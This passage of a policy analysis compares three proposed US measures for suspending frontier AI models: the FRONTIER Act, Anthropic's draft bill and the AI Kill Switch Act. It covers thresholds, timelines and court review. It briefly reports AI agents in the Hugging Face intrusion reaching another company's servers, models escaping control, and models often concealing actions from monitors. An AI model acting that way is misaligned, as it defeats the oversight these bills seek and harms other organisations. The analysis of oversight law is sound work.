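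The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, so a verifier that wants to keep the contract would have a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules, and the department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too risky. However, the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so people harmed by a careless review could rarely recover anything from them.

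In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". If a company had to pass that examination before its staff could use a model, the examination would become a license for internal use.

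### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

An emergency order can resemble the withdrawal of a license, even though the developer never needed one. Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

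The secretary could act in two steps. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, and would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would expire after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, which would last for 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Without a renewal, the longest possible suspension would be

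45 + 90 = 135 days.

Every order would have to state what would get it lifted, unlike the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic in June 2026. But a court could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a judge might never review it. The June restrictions lasted only 18 days, so an order that short under this bill could deprive a company of its best product without any court deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

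The bill would make Section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would not necessarily prevent another order like the one in June, since the department could again give a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the model.

The power could help prevent a theft if officials learned of weak security in time. The secretary could, for example, suspend internal use until the company installed particular protections. But the list of activities that the secretary can suspend omits storage, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "storage" of a model. A developer that had finished training a model and was only keeping the badly guarded file would be doing none of the three things on the list.

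After a theft, an order would have much less effect. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and was working with them. It would also cover their modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would not bind a thief working independently, who could keep using the stolen copy, or a foreign company that had distilled the model. The secretary could still stop the developer from training an even more dangerous model with the same weak security.

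Critics doubt that the department would be ready to use the power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes the power's extension to internal use but notes that only the verifiers of the biggest companies would have to alert the secretary to an imminent risk, and that the secretary would not have to respond. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* predicts that the office would be unprepared and have too few resources. It also objects that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, which would become a bigger problem if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

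### Two rival emergency powers

Anthropic prefers to have a judge decide whether the government can suspend a model. In October 2026, Politico revealed that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Reuters reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model, but neither it nor any other federal agency could suspend one itself. The draft's threshold for deaths, injuries and damage is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but its list of causes is shorter, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control.

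The draft also includes duties of the kinds described above. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. In AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says developers would have to maintain a robust security program, a duty that would apply before a theft.

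Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making a suspension harder, since it lost two models to a government letter in June, but that does not make the idea wrong. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so asking one first need not cause much delay. The larger difference is that officials would have to show their evidence to an independent person, whereas in June they never published it. A compromise would let the secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

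The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would let the secretary of homeland security order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown after an incident. Companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days and, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, would not have to wait for a final order first.

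| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The homeland security secretary |
| What must happen first | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk, from fewer causes | An incident that has already occurred |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Yes | Apparently, since it covers use as well as release | Probably not |
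| When a court is involved | After a final order, up to 45 days later | Before any suspension | After the order, if the company asks |

The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether these limits would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill probably would not cover the research prototype responsible for most of the intrusion, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. Whether the bill would cover GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled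 once the agents had reached another company's servers.

A theft by people would not trigger the Kill Switch Act either. If a stolen copy later killed ten people or did $100 million in damage, officials could perhaps treat that as an incident, but the order would go to the developer, which could not shut down the thief's copy. The bill does have one advantage over the FRONTIER Act, in that it would let the department investigate and demand documents and testimony.

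The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the political objection that the administration of the day would decide when to use the power. The administration could act only after an incident, which limits this somewhat. But the bill counts concealing an action from a monitor as an incident, even if no harm follows. Models do this often enough that an administration looking for a reason to act against a particular company could probably find one.

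### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Kill Switch Act to the Homeland Security Committee, and both would lapse on January 3 unless they passed. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wanted a vote before then. Anthropic's draft was still a private document. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether Senate negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

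Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, its lead Republican sponsor. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover one of the most important uses of unreleased models. Trump, who would have to sign any bill, suggested in September that existing powers were sufficient.

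The sponsors will also have to manage the change from state to federal rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the original bill's limits on state regulation target the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those limits have no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year to publish federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. Capitol Releases quotes the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. Otherwise, a developer could lose a model during those months and have no state or federal duty to report it.
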